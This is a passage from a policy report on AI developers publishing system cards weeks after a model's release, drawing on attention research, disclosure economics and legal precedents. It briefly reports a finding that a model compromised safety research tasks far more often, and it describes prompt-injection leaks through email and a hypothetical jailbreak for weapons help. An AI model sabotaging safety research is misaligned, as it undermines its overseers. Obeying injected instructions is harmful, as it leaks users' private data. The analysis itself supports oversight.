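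Some specialists read system cards closely. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises a Norwegian research centre's comparison of that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The centre highlighted the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model had also become worse at resisting prompt injection and at handling risks of self-harm. Anthropic had reported all this, but the centre thought it had done so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. An ordinary user who read only the summary could easily have missed it.

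Researchers also reviewed the card for OpenAI's child-abuse image detector, and reporters asked experts about Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. So there is good evidence that specialists read cards, at least for the best-known models. It is much less clear that their findings reach users, or that users act on them. None of these examples includes a customer who changed models or a user who stopped uploading documents. The study of local governments also gives some reason for doubt, since even professional buyers often got little from the forms they requested.

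If people learn about a model from specialists, they have to wait for the specialists' analysis as well as the late card. For example, if the card comes out on day 22 and a research group takes another week to analyse it, the public gets the analysis on day 29.

### Two ways to measure the gap

Epoch AI, a research organisation, ranks language models on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. A 22-day lag is a little under half that time.

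The table compares three lags from earlier in this report with those seven weeks (49 days) and with the total use of an imaginary model that people use for 300 days. In the last column, people use the model twice as much per day during the first 50 days as afterward.

| Lag | Share of a seven-week lead | Share of 300 days' even use | Share if early use is double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 days (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 45% | 7% | 13% |
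| 42 days (Grok 4, by the date on its card) | 86% | 14% | 24% |
| 87 days (GPT-4o, text) | 178% | 29% | 39% |

The share of the lead measures how much of a model's time at the top passes without a card. During that time, reviewers compare the model with its rivals and many businesses consider switching to it. A lag of more than 100% means that a typical leader would have lost its place before its card was published. The measure has limits, because most models never lead the index, and a model that has lost the lead by a point can still attract many new customers.

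For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 45% may even be too low. Epoch gives the June version of the model a score of 146.2 and OpenAI's o3 a score of 147.1. If the March version was no better than the June one, any lead it had probably ended when OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, the day Google published Gemini's card. The model would then have had no card for the whole time it led. This is uncertain because Epoch's margins of error for the two scores overlap almost completely.

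The share of use that happens before the card is published is the better measure of harm that can occur each time someone uses the model, such as a wrong answer about health or a leaked email. If a card published 22 days after release leads people to take more care, they can still do so for 93% of the model's use. This figure depends heavily on how use changes over time. If daily use grew steadily from zero over the 300 days, the first 22 days would account for only about 0.5% of the total.

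The two measures can give opposite impressions of the same customer. A business might choose a model in the week after its release and keep it for 300 days. Only 7% of its use would come before the card, but all of its use would result from a choice made without one. The share of use is therefore the fairer measure for people who can easily switch models, and the share of the lead is fairer for those who choose once and stay.

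### Weights that nobody can recall

Both measures assume that a late card can still do some good. This is easier with a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can change or withdraw it after release. For example, OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. According to Simula, Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every user after the US government barred foreigners from using them.

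Other developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that people can download and run it on their own machines. They can take down the download page later, but they can't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

Suppose a hosted model and a downloadable one are both released without a card, and on day 22 the developers discover that a simple jailbreak gets either model to help with biological weapons. The developer of the hosted model can add a filter that night, and it will apply to everyone who uses the model from then on. The developer of the downloadable model can publish a warning and a repaired version, but people who already have the old one must hear about the problem and choose to replace it. Someone who wants help with a weapon will keep the old copy. Chae and colleagues write that developers of downloadable models often have no practical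 way to monitor how people use them or to correct misuse.

The problem also affects models derived from the original. People adapt downloaded weights for new purposes and share the results, or use one model's answers to train another. Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose in a standard way which models influenced theirs. Someone using an adapted version may not know which original it came from, and so may never learn that the original's late card describes a flaw their model shares.

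If a model's weights are downloadable, researchers can test it before the card is published, without the developer's filters or permission, and the version they test won't change. Outsiders therefore depend less on the card to find out what the model can do. But they can start only after the release, when anyone else can download the weights too, so for these models it matters more that the developer publishes what it knows beforehand.

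The legal deadlines may not cover them. Disclosure duties in Europe and California apply only above a threshold of training compute. Chae and colleagues put Europe's threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a downloadable Chinese model released in April 2026, took 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold. If the estimate is right, its developer could probably have published the weights without ever writing a safety report and still not have missed either deadline.

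## How delay affects attention and what silence signals

Journalists and researchers read system cards on other people's behalf, and if they have moved on to another model by the time a card comes out, its findings may not reach many other people. A delay can also be informative, because a developer with reassuring safety results has a reason to publish them early. Researchers have studied both effects, but mostly outside AI, so it is uncertain how well their results apply to system cards.

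### How fast attention fades

Wu and Huberman (2007), in *Novelty and Collective Attention*, measured how quickly people lost interest in stories on Digg, a website where a million users voted for news they liked. They counted the votes for 1,110 stories every minute for a day after each story reached the front page. In their model, people who know a story pass it on, so its audience grows by some percentage each minute, and that percentage shrinks as the story gets older. A factor r describes the shrinkage. It starts at 1, and after t minutes it is roughly

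r = e^(−0.4 × t^0.4)

After three hours, r had fallen below 0.03, so a story's audience was growing at less than 3% of its original rate. A story had lost half of its total novelty, measured as the area under the curve, after 69 minutes.

At that rate, no interest in a model's launch would remain after 22 days. But a card published on day 22 is a new story with some novelty. The half-life therefore measures how quickly interest in the launch fades, and is a much weaker guide to how many people will read the card. Wu and Huberman also note that the exact rate depends on the medium, and people surely discuss a leading AI model for longer than an average story on Digg.

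Novelty may not have been the cause, either. Stories usually stayed on Digg's front page for only one to two hours, so users may have stopped voting because they no longer saw them. *Attention and Visibility in an Information Rich World* (2013) separated the two explanations and found no sign that Twitter users preferred newer links after accounting for how visible the links were. Its results for Digg suggested the same, but less clearly. If visibility is what matters, a developer can draw more attention to a late card, for example by showing every user a notice in the app instead of adding a file to a list of documents.

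Public attention also seems to shift faster than it used to. Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, found that a hashtag stayed among the 50 most used on Twitter for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. Google searches, Reddit discussions and interest in films also rose and fell more steeply over the years. Scientific citations and visits to Wikipedia pages hardly changed, perhaps because popularity matters less there. A safety researcher comparing a new card with older ones probably behaves more like someone citing a paper than someone using a hashtag, so a card delayed by a few weeks should lose more readers among the general public than among specialists.

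To explain the trend, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues built a model in which topics compete for limited attention. People copy one another's interest in a topic until they tire of it, and then newer topics take over. They also forget, so an old topic can come back. A late card could revive interest in a model, but it would have to compete with whatever else was new that day. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out on the day OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini.

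### Drug alerts on Fridays

Releasing information a few days earlier or later can change how much attention it gets, even when it concerns people's health. *The Friday Effect* (Diestre, Barber and Santaló, 2019) compared, by day of the week, 441 alerts that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued from 1999 to 2016 to warn doctors and patients about newly discovered side effects. People shared Friday alerts 34% less on social media, and 23% to 66% fewer news articles mentioned them.

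Friday alerts also seemed to do less good. The researchers looked at reports of side effects one, three and six months after each alert. They estimated that moving a Friday alert to another weekday would reduce all drug side effects by 9% to 12% and deaths by 22% to 36%. The difference was smaller over the longer periods, which suggests that people did eventually learn of Friday alerts.

The figures for attention are more reliable than the figures for deaths. The death figures come from an FDA database that includes unverified reports, and the FDA warns that the database alone can't show that a drug caused a particular problem. Friday alerts may also have differed from others in ways besides timing, since companies that had lobbied the FDA were 49% to 56% more likely to have their alerts announced on a Friday. Joseph Ross of Yale's medical school told Medscape, in *Are Friday Drug Safety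 Alerts Deadly?* (2022), that he believed the effect was real but that the day mattered much less than whether the FDA issued an alert at all. Pharmacists, electronic health records and professional guidelines pass on the information whatever day it comes out.

The study is good evidence that the press and the public can miss a safety warning because of when it appears. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to system cards. An FDA alert concerns one drug, goes to more than 500,000 email subscribers and can change what a doctor prescribes the next morning. A card covers dozens of risks, and few of its readers can act on it on other people's behalf, as a doctor can for patients. The day of the week also explains little about the late cards described earlier, because the first cards for GPT-4o, deep research and Gemini 2.5 Pro all came out between Tuesday and Thursday, and the date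 on Grok 4's card is a Wednesday.

Diestre thought the FDA should hold a Friday alert until the following week, because the extra attention would more than make up for the lost days. A developer could defend a short delay in the same way, since a card might get less attention on launch day, when reporters are writing about what the new model can do. The FDA replied that it "can't delay or hold on to critical safety information". It often learns of a side effect when patients are already taking the drug, so it can only choose between warning them now and warning them later. A developer also chooses the launch date, so it can publish the card on a quieter news day a few days before launch, without leaving anyone to use the model uninformed. Even Diestre's reasoning supports waiting only a few days, far fewer than 22.

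### First impressions after a correction

Some people will hear about a late card and still go by what they thought of the model in its first week. Psychologists have studied a related problem called the continued influence effect, in which people keep relying on information after learning that it was wrong. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* describes the usual experiment. People read about a warehouse fire that is first attributed to carelessly stored flammable liquids, and some of them later read that the liquids did not cause it. When asked, for instance, what could have caused the explosions, those who read the correction blame the liquids less than people who saw no correction, but often more than people who never read about the liquids.

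A false claim still has a small effect, on average, after it is corrected. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of −0.05, which only just reached statistical significance. Corrections worked less well after a delay, when the first claim came from a credible source, or when people had heard it several times. A launch claim that a well-known company has repeated for three weeks meets all of these conditions. But corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original claim, and the developer writes both the launch claims and the system card.

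*Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a correction can work better after a claim than alongside it. In the experiment, 2,683 people saw 18 true and 18 false headlines, with a "true" or "false" tag before, during or after each headline, or no tag at all. A week later, they rated the headlines again without tags. People who had seen the tags after the headlines misjudged 25.3% fewer headlines than those who had seen no tags, and people who had seen them alongside the headlines misjudged 8.6% fewer. Tags shown beforehand had little or no benefit. The researchers think a tag shown afterwards works as feedback, which people remember better once they have made up their own minds.

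This doesn't really contradict the finding about delay, because "afterwards" in this experiment meant immediately after reading the headline. Brashier and colleagues suggest that a longer wait might help further, since delayed feedback sometimes improves learning, but they didn't test it. Everyone in the tagged groups also saw the tags, whereas someone who read about a model in March might never see the card published in April.

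Researchers still disagree about how well corrections work in general. In *Nature Human Behaviour* in December 2025, Butler and colleagues argued that corrections of scientific misinformation are effective, and Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended their own meta-analysis in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*.

The bigger difficulty in applying this research is that a late card usually adds information rather than correcting a falsehood. The prompt injection results Google published in June didn't contradict its claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro led common benchmarks. A business that thought highly of the model had to add a serious weakness to an accurate but incomplete view of it, which may be easier than giving up a false belief. The research applies better when a developer replaces a published figure, as Google did in May 2025 when it lowered the model's reported improvement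 on image prompts. Some readers of the April card probably still remember the higher figure.

### What the press wrote about Gemini 2.5 Pro

When Google released the model in March 2025, early articles covered where to try it for free, and Mowshowitz called it the new state of the art in the title of his review. By early April, reporters were asking why it had no card, and the delay itself had become news, which it could not have been on launch day.

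This attention may have done little to publicize the card's results. The day after the card appeared, Kahn and Nolan published an article in Fortune with ten paragraphs on its lateness, its thinness and what Bankston suspected. None of the ten gives a result from the card, such as the change in how often the model broke Google's content rules. Kahn and Nolan gave one sentence, also without results, to OpenAI's safety report for o3 and o4-mini, which had come out with the models that week. They then discussed OpenAI's revised safety framework, which no longer included persuasion among the dangers the company would assess before a release.

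The late card therefore got far more space than the one published on time, but readers learned about Google's conduct and hardly anything about the model's risks, partly because Google put few results in the card. The most important finding, the cyberattack alert, came out eleven days after the article. One article is a very small sample, and OpenAI's report gave critics less to complain about.

The attention had some practical effect. The complaints continued until August, when British parliamentarians wrote their letter and Google told TIME who its outside testers were. If the first card had been equally thin but on time, it might have caused less argument and put less pressure on Google to name the testers.

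Studies of retracted scientific papers offer a rough comparison, because a retraction also brings important news, sometimes about safety, to people who may have already read the work. In the data behind *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025), news outlets mentioned the papers 10,671 times before retraction and 4,971 times afterwards. Mentions on X fell from 288,357 to 115,725, while mentions on blogs rose from 2,674 to 3,914. These are totals, so they also depend on how long each paper had been out before its retraction. Still, the rise in blog mentions suggests some writers pay more attention after a retraction, even as the general press loses interest.

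*Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) found that papers with more citations got significantly more attention when journals retracted them, and lost more citations afterwards. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) notes that people have often stopped paying attention to a paper before its retraction, but that the retraction can sometimes make it more visible. If late cards work the same way, people would notice a late card for a flagship model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro but overlook one for a minor model. The comparison is loose because most late cards, unlike retractions, don't indicate that something was wrong.

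Readers can also overlook a card published on launch day amid the other launch news, especially if it is nearly 200 pages long. Simula thought they had nearly missed the finding about Claude Mythos 5 and safety research tasks. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview had less competition for attention because there was no public release at the time. But if a card is published at launch, researchers can at least find an overlooked result in the first week.

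Settling whether delay reduces attention to the findings would require comparing many late and punctual cards. A researcher could choose each card's three most serious findings and count the articles that mention them in the first 90 days after the model's release, excluding articles that mention only the lateness. Counting from the card's publication instead would include attention that came too late for early users. The comparison should match models by fame and by the seriousness of the findings, because a frightening result gets coverage whenever it comes out. A developer could run a better test by choosing at random whether to publish each card on launch day or three days earlier, which would test the effect of launch news without leaving users uninformed.

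The studies above don't include such a comparison for system cards, and there may not be one. It would be feasible, since Serghiou, Marton and Ioannidis (2021) set out to compare attention before and after retraction using records of 3,008 papers in *Media and social media attention to retracted articles according to Altmetric*. The main obstacle is that few well-known models have had late cards.

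### Why silence can be bad news

People can draw conclusions from the absence of a model's system card. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why a seller with private information might reveal it even if no law required it. If sellers with good news always publish it, buyers will assume that a silent seller has bad news.

Suppose a reliable test gives every new model a safety score from 1 to 5, and each score is equally common. Developers can publish the score or say nothing, but they can't lie. If they all said nothing, readers would assume the average, 3, so a developer with a 4 or 5 would gain by publishing. Readers would then know that the remaining developers had a 1, 2 or 3 and assume 2, so a developer with a 3 would publish as well. That leaves the 1s and 2s, whose average is 1.5, so the 2s publish too. Only developers with a 1 then stay silent,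 and readers can infer their score from the silence.

Silence signals a poor score only if readers know that the developer has a score, notice when it is missing and can trust published scores. Publishing must also take no effort, but a system card can take weeks to write.

Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, showed in 1985 that a company can hide bad results by staying silent if readers can't be sure the company has anything to report. Suppose half of all developers haven't finished the test by release, for reasons unrelated to their models' safety. Their models average 3, which raises readers' estimate for a silent developer to about 2.6, so developers with a 1 or a 2 now do better to say nothing. If only one developer in ten hasn't finished, the estimate is about 1.7, and a developer with a 2 is better off publishing. Developers can therefore hide more bad results when more of them are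 silent for innocent reasons.

Bankston suggested that Google's card was thin and late either because tests were unfinished or because of a policy of holding results back. Neither explanation requires a bad test result, though releasing a model before finishing its safety tests would itself be a serious failing.

Real readers also tend to be too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument with a simple game in which a sender had private information and could choose whether to share it with a receiver. Senders shared favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as Grossman and Milgrom would expect. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless repeated feedback let them learn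 from their mistakes.

Ordinary users of an AI model are probably like players who get no feedback. They see few launches, may not know that a card should exist, and never find out what was missing if the developer doesn't publish one. Journalists and safety researchers see many launches, and when a late card appears, they can see what the developer hadn't disclosed. They were suspicious of Google within days. A developer that publishes late may therefore lose some goodwill among specialists but hardly any customers, and the pressure to disclose that Grossman and Milgrom described would then be weak.

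### How tolerated lateness weakens the signal

A hypothetical example shows how much a sceptical reader could learn from a missing card. Suppose developers release 1,000 models, and tests reveal something troubling in 200 of them. Of the cards for those 200 models, 80%, or 160, are late. The delays needn't be deliberate, because a team that finds something troubling may need longer to investigate it and write it up.

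If 30% of the cards for the other 800 models are late, that adds 240 late cards. Of the 400 late cards, 160 have a troubling finding, so a late card has a 40% chance of containing one. If only 2% of the other cards are late, they add 16, and the chance rises to 160 out of 176, or 91%.

| How often cards without a troubling finding are late | Late cards with a troubling finding | Late cards without one | Chance of trouble if the card is late | Chance of trouble if it is on time |
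|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 160 | 16 | 91% | 5% |
| 10% | 160 | 80 | 67% | 5% |
| 30% | 160 | 240 | 40% | 7% |
| 80% | 160 | 640 | 20% | 20% |

In the last row, all cards are equally likely to be late, so a reader learns nothing from a missing card. A trusting reader, like many of those in the experiment by Jin and colleagues, would stay at 20% in every row and so would be most wrong where late cards are rarest.

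Even if 40% of late cards contain something troubling, most do not, so lateness is poor grounds for accusing a particular developer of hiding something. It is a better reason for caution. A hospital choosing between two similar models could reasonably wait for the missing card if models with late cards were twice as likely to have a serious problem.

The example assumes a fixed share of troubling cards are late, but that share would probably change. If late cards became rare, a developer with a troubling finding would know that a delay would attract suspicion, and might publish on time. Suppose only 10% of troubling cards were late, and still 2% of the others. Then 20 late cards would have a troubling finding and 16 would not, so the chance that a late card had one would be 56%, down from 91%. But readers would be better off, because 180 of the 200 troubling findings would be public at release,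 compared with 40 before.

Nobody knows how often a late system card means bad results. The late cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro and deep research reported models close to a danger threshold, but OpenAI published the card for GPT-6 Astra on time even though the model was in its highest category of cyber risk. Lateness has therefore not been a dependable sign of bad news. It may become a better one now that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic usually publish on launch day and California requires a report by then. A missing card from one of these companies has fewer ordinary explanations than it had in the spring of 2025. If customers and regulators again came to accept three-week delays as normal, a developer with a troubling result could wait that long without standing out, and a developer that was merely slow would have no way to show that this was the only reason.

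## Whether a later card makes good the omission

A developer that publishes a card late can claim that the card fully makes up for the delay. Whether it does depends on the complaint. The developer may have broken a promise, or people may have chosen the model without facts they needed. The developer's silence may also have given them a wrong impression of the model. Outsiders also couldn't check the developer's work during the gap.

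### Four complaints about a late card

A broken promise is the easiest failure to correct with a later card, provided the promise had no deadline. The White House commitments set no date for reports, so a company that publishes after 22 days has kept to their wording. A developer that misses California's deadline can end the violation by publishing, but it will still have been late. Forlini reports that the Midas Project found risk assessments missing from OpenAI's cards. If OpenAI did owe them, adding them now would complete the cards, but the assessments would also be late.

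If people chose a model without relevant information, a late card lets them choose again. How much that helps depends on whether they can reverse the first choice. For someone who can easily switch chatbots, a late card is nearly as useful as one published at launch. Someone who uploaded a confidential file in the first week can stop uploading more, but can't take back the one already sent.

Many users don't know that a card should exist, so its absence may leave them with no impression at all. An omission misleads mainly in combination with something the developer did say. American securities law makes a similar distinction. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities arising in connection with prospectuses and communications*, a seller can be liable for leaving out an important fact if its other statements are misleading without it. By that standard, Google's benchmark claims for Gemini 2.5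 Pro were not misleading without the prompt injection results, but a claim that people could safely connect the model to their email would have been. A late card corrects a wrong impression only for people who read it or hear about it, and some of them will keep relying on what they first thought.

A later card lets outsiders check the developer's tests and review its decision to release, but it comes too late for the warnings they would have given during the gap. Suppose a researcher reading a launch-day card would have noticed on day 3 that the developer had tested a filter only in English. The developer could have fixed the filter that week. If the card comes out on day 22 instead, the same researcher notices the problem on day 25. Checking can also get harder with time. If the developer has replaced the version it launched, outsiders can read that version's scores but can't repeat the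 tests.

### Three people and one card

Suppose a developer releases a model and publishes its card 22 days later. The card reports that hidden instructions in an email can often make the model leak private information, as happened in Google's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

On day 5, a woman connected the model to her email, had it sort her inbox, and never used it again. A card at launch might have stopped her. The card published on day 22 can only help her look for damage, change her passwords and warn people whose messages may have leaked. If nobody had sent her a malicious email, she lost nothing, though she could not have known that on day 5. The card helps her only if she hears about it, which is unlikely now that she has stopped using the model.

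On day 10, a business signed a one-year contract for $120,000 to have the model answer customers' emails. To use the model safely, the business needs extra protections that cost $30,000 a year. A rival model that doesn't need them would have cost $130,000. If the card had been available then, the business would have compared $150,000 with $130,000 and chosen the rival.

When the card comes out, the contract has 353 days left. If the business can't leave, its cheapest safe option is to stay and buy the protections, which brings the year's total to about $149,000. If it can leave and pay only for the 12 days it has used, it spends about $3,900 on the first model and $125,700 on the rival, or roughly $130,000. The card alone therefore lets the business avoid running the model unprotected for the rest of the year. A right to leave would also save it about $19,000, minus the cost of moving to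 the rival, so the right is worth nothing if moving costs more than that. Either way, its customers' emails went through an unprotected model for 12 days.

A researcher who begins work on day 30, eight days after the card was published, can plan her study from it just as well as if it had come out at launch. She loses only the extra work other groups might have done with an earlier card, since she could have drawn on a month of their analysis instead of about a week's.

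### The case for cure and the reply to it

Like the researcher, everyone who starts using the model after day 22 has a card from the start, and they may be most of its users if the model stays in use for a year. OpenAI's deep research is the clearest example, because subscribers on cheaper plans, presumably a much larger group than the Pro subscribers, never used the tool without a card.

A late card also completes the record, so a regulator comparing models two years later will find the same results whether the card came out on the first day or the twenty-second. If those results show a low risk, a defender of the developer can say that nobody was harmed, because the danger early users didn't know about was small.

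Against this, early users took a risk they couldn't assess, and a good result doesn't justify having withheld the information from them. If it did, any gamble that paid off would be excusable. A federal appeals court in Washington took this view of doctors in *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 case about a doctor who had not told a patient of a risk. It held that courts should judge a failure to disclose by what information the doctor knew or should have known the patient needed at the time, not by hindsight.

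The strength of the reply depends on what the developer knew on launch day. If it had finished its tests and found little risk, early users were about as safe as the developer believed, and they lacked only the means to confirm it. The reply is strongest in this case, but the developer also had the least excuse for publishing late, because it already had the results. If the tests were unfinished, the developer couldn't assess the risk either, and the reassuring result on day 22 was partly luck.

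"Low risk" can refer to only some of the risks. The finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably help anyone build a weapon would have been of no use to a business that suffered a leak through prompt injection.

### When the missing facts would have changed nobody's decision

The reply is weakest if the card contains nothing that would have led anyone to avoid the model or use it differently, because it is then hard to say what early users lost.

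The *Canterbury* court faced the same problem. The patient was 19 when he had a back operation. He fell in hospital while recovering, and within hours he had symptoms of paralysis. He testified that the surgeon had not told him of any danger, and his mother testified that the surgeon had described the operation to her as no more serious than any other. At the trial, the surgeon said that about 1% of such operations could be expected to lead to paralysis. The appeals court decided that a jury should hear the case.

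In *Canterbury v. Spence*, the court ruled that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant in deciding whether to go ahead. But a patient can win damages for negligence only if the undisclosed risk comes about and causes harm, and if a prudent person who knew of it would probably have refused the treatment. Otherwise the omission, "however unpardonable", has no legal consequence. The court asked what a prudent person would have decided because it did not want to rely on the patient's own word, which after an injury is little more than a guess about what he would have chosen before it.

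By this test, Google would have a good defence over the cyberattack alert, which gave ordinary users little reason to avoid the model. Its defence would be much weaker over prompt injection, because a prudent business might well have waited or added protections.

The comparison with medicine fails in two respects. First, a doctor usually knows the patient's circumstances, while a developer has millions of users in different circumstances. A fact that would change only one user's decision in a thousand would still change a thousand decisions per million users, so some users would almost always have decided differently had they known. Second, some of the people at risk never use the model. A hospital's security team might have updated its servers sooner if it had read about the cyber alert in March. The team had no say in whether Google released the model, and the rules on informed consent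 don't cover people in that position.

Sometimes the missing facts would have changed nothing, and then the complaint about uninformed choice has little force. Someone could answer that people have a right to decide for themselves even when the facts wouldn't change their minds. *Canterbury* gives this some support, because the court also treated an operation without informed consent as a battery, a wrong against the patient's body that is separate from negligence. But the parallel is weak, because chatbot users start the conversations themselves and nothing is done to their bodies.

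The complaints about the broken promise and the lack of outside checking remain, because neither depends on what users would have decided. During the gap, only the developer knows what is in the card, so outsiders also have to take its word that they are missing nothing important. The *Canterbury* court left most of the case for the patient to prove, but required the doctor to prove any special reason for staying silent, partly because the doctor usually has the evidence. That is a good argument for making the developer show, once the card is out, that the omission was harmless.

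### How other fields treat late information

Other fields have stricter or looser rules than medicine. The last column of the table shows how each rule would apply to a card published 22 days after release.

| Practice | When the information is due | What late disclosure achieves | Would a card on day 22 be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | Before the patient agrees to treatment | Little for that patient, who can win damages for negligence only if the silence led to harm | Yes, if nobody came to harm through not knowing |
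| Sale of securities | Before or with delivery | The buyer can still return the security | No |
| Product warnings | At sale, and again if the seller learns of a serious risk | It meets the later duty only | Only in part |
| Clinical trial results | Usually within a year of the trial's completion | It is on time | Yes, but new drugs need approval before sale |

Securities law is the strictest. Companies that sell shares to the public have to give buyers a prospectus, a document that describes the investment and its risks. Section 5 of the Securities Act, *Prohibitions relating to interstate commerce and the mails*, bars anyone from sending a buyer such a security unless a prospectus comes with it or before it. If a seller breaks this rule, the buyer can sue to return the security and recover the price with interest, minus any income received from it. The buyer doesn't have to show that the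 prospectus contained bad news or would have changed the decision. A seller accused of making misleading statements can reduce the payment by proving that something else caused the buyer's loss, but the U.S. Code doesn't allow that defence against a claim under section 5.

In *Diskin v. Lomasney & Co*, Chief Judge Friendly (1971) considered whether a late prospectus could cure an earlier breach. In September 1968 a broker, Lomasney, offered a customer, Diskin, 5,000 shares in a travel company by letter, without the prospectus the law required. Diskin received a final prospectus before he paid $60,000 for the shares the following February. Almost nine months later he asked for his money back. Friendly ordered the broker to return the $60,000 with interest in exchange for the shares.

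Friendly conceded that this might seem harsh, since Diskin could have read the prospectus before he paid. But he thought Congress had probably preferred that people read it when they receive an offer rather than when the bill arrives. A seller could not "achieve absolution simply by returning to the road of virtue" before taking the money. The woman in the example is in a worse position than Diskin, because he got the prospectus before he paid, while she got the card 17 days after she connected her email.

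Under a related rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Information available to purchaser at time of contract of sale*, a court deciding whether a seller's statements misled a buyer ignores anything the buyer learned only after the sale. If a similar rule applied to the business that signed on day 10, a court would consider only what the developer had published by then.

There are good reasons not to copy all of this for system cards. The rule exists partly to deter sellers. Friendly pointed out that Congress had just given sellers several lawful ways to make early offers and very likely wanted to keep them from trying others. A refund also means little to people who used a model for free. And even in securities law, the buyer has only one year from the violation to sue.

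Product law is closer to the situation of a developer whose users already have the model, because it sometimes requires sellers to give a warning after the sale. The main statement of this rule is section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of legal principles that American judges often follow. *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway*, a 2012 decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, sets out the rule's four conditions. A seller must give the warning if (1) it knows or should know of a substantial risk, (2) it can identify the people who need warning and can assume that they don't know of the risk, (3) a warning can reach them and they can act on it, and (4) the risk is great enough to justify the trouble.

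The case concerned a man who was seriously injured when he fell from the back of a golf car at a racetrack in 2006. The manufacturer, Textron, had put a decal on the dashboard, where someone riding on the back would not see it. Three years before the accident, a lawyer for the family of someone killed in a similar fall had asked Textron to put a warning on the back of its cars. Textron began doing so in 2008. The people suing argued that Textron knew of the danger when it sold the car and that it learned more afterwards. The court allowed them to present evidence of a continuing duty to warn, but had not yet decided whether Textron was liable.

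A company's duty to warn customers after a sale is separate from, and additional to, its duty to warn them at the sale. A company that knew of a danger on the day of the sale and warned customers a month later has met the later duty but still failed in the earlier one. If courts treated late system cards the same way, a developer would owe its users the late card anyway, and publishing it would not make up for the omission at launch.

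The four conditions also suggest that posting the later card on a website may not be enough. The developer of a hosted model can reach most of its customers by email or in the app, and they can then disconnect a mailbox or change a setting. A developer that has published a model's weights often doesn't know who has them. It would then have a better excuse for not warning people individually, and so a stronger reason to publish the card before they download the weights.

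### Trial results and review by a regulator

Clinical trials look like the best precedent for late cards. According to the National Library of Medicine, researchers must normally submit the results of a trial covered by the rules within a year of its primary completion date, roughly the day they finish collecting data on the main question. They can take longer if no regulator has yet approved the product for any use and the sponsor certifies that it is still developing the product and may seek approval. A delay of 22 days is short by these standards.

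Regulatory review explains much of this tolerance. Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs*, nobody may market a new drug in the United States without an approval in effect. While an early trial's results remain unpublished, patients can't buy the drug at a pharmacy, and they won't be able to before the FDA has examined the evidence.

When the FDA does approve a drug, its deadlines for publishing the review are much shorter than a year. The U.S. Code requires the agency to publish a summary within 48 hours, unless it has to remove confidential material first. The summary must include any critical issues and any disagreements, with the company or among the reviewers, and how they were resolved. If the drug's active ingredient is new, the agency must publish the full set of documents within 30 days. These deadlines apply even though experts have already checked the drug on the public's behalf.

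Prior review can't fully explain the one-year deadline, because the deadline also covers trials of drugs already on sale. Doctors may prescribe such a drug for months while the results of a new trial remain unpublished. The extra time presumably reflects how long it takes to analyse a trial. Still, the regulator will have reviewed the drug at least once before it went on sale.

Neither the United States nor Europe has a real equivalent for AI of the review that regulators give a drug before it is sold. The European Union's AI Office receives reports, but a company doesn't need its approval to launch, and the UK AI Security Institute tests only the models that companies choose to share. A developer that cites clinical trials to justify a late card is therefore asking to delay publication without the outside review that makes such a delay tolerable for drugs.

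If Google had followed the FDA's timetable for Gemini 2.5 Pro, it would have published a summary by 27 March 2025 and the full results by 24 April. It published its first short card on 16 April, 20 days after the summary would have been due, and the dangerous-capability results on 28 April, four days after the full results would have been due. Google could reasonably object that FDA staff spend months reviewing a drug before those deadlines begin, so they have already written most of what they publish. But Google said it had also finished testing before the release.

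### What would make a late card a better repair

A developer that missed the launch can start by explaining the delay in the card itself. Clinical trials offer a model, since a sponsor that needs more time to report results can ask the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for an extension, and the agency decides whether the reason is good enough. Nobody evaluates an AI developer's reason in this way, so it could be self-serving. But a specific reason is easier to check than a vague one such as "We were still finalising the documentation". If the developer says that an outside laboratory had not finished two virology tests, for example, the laboratory could contradict it.

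A later card should give the date of the test for each severe risk and the version of the model tested. Readers could then tell whether the developer knew before release that the risk was low or just got lucky. This would take almost no effort, because the developer must know when it ran the tests.

Early users also need to hear about the card. A notice telling them what to do would be more useful than one saying only that a document is available, which would help few of them. For example, it could tell anyone who connected an email account during the first three weeks to check it for messages they didn't send. The woman who used the model once, on day 5, depends entirely on a notice like this.

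For businesses, the most valuable addition would be a chance to leave contracts they signed during the gap. According to the SEC Historical Society (1969), American securities firms suggested something similar after the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed in 1941 that investors receive a form of prospectus a reasonable time before they agreed to buy. Under the firms' counter-proposal, a sale would be final if the seller had sent the prospectus in time to arrive by the business day before. Other investors who had bought within seven days of the offering taking effect could back out by notifying the seller.

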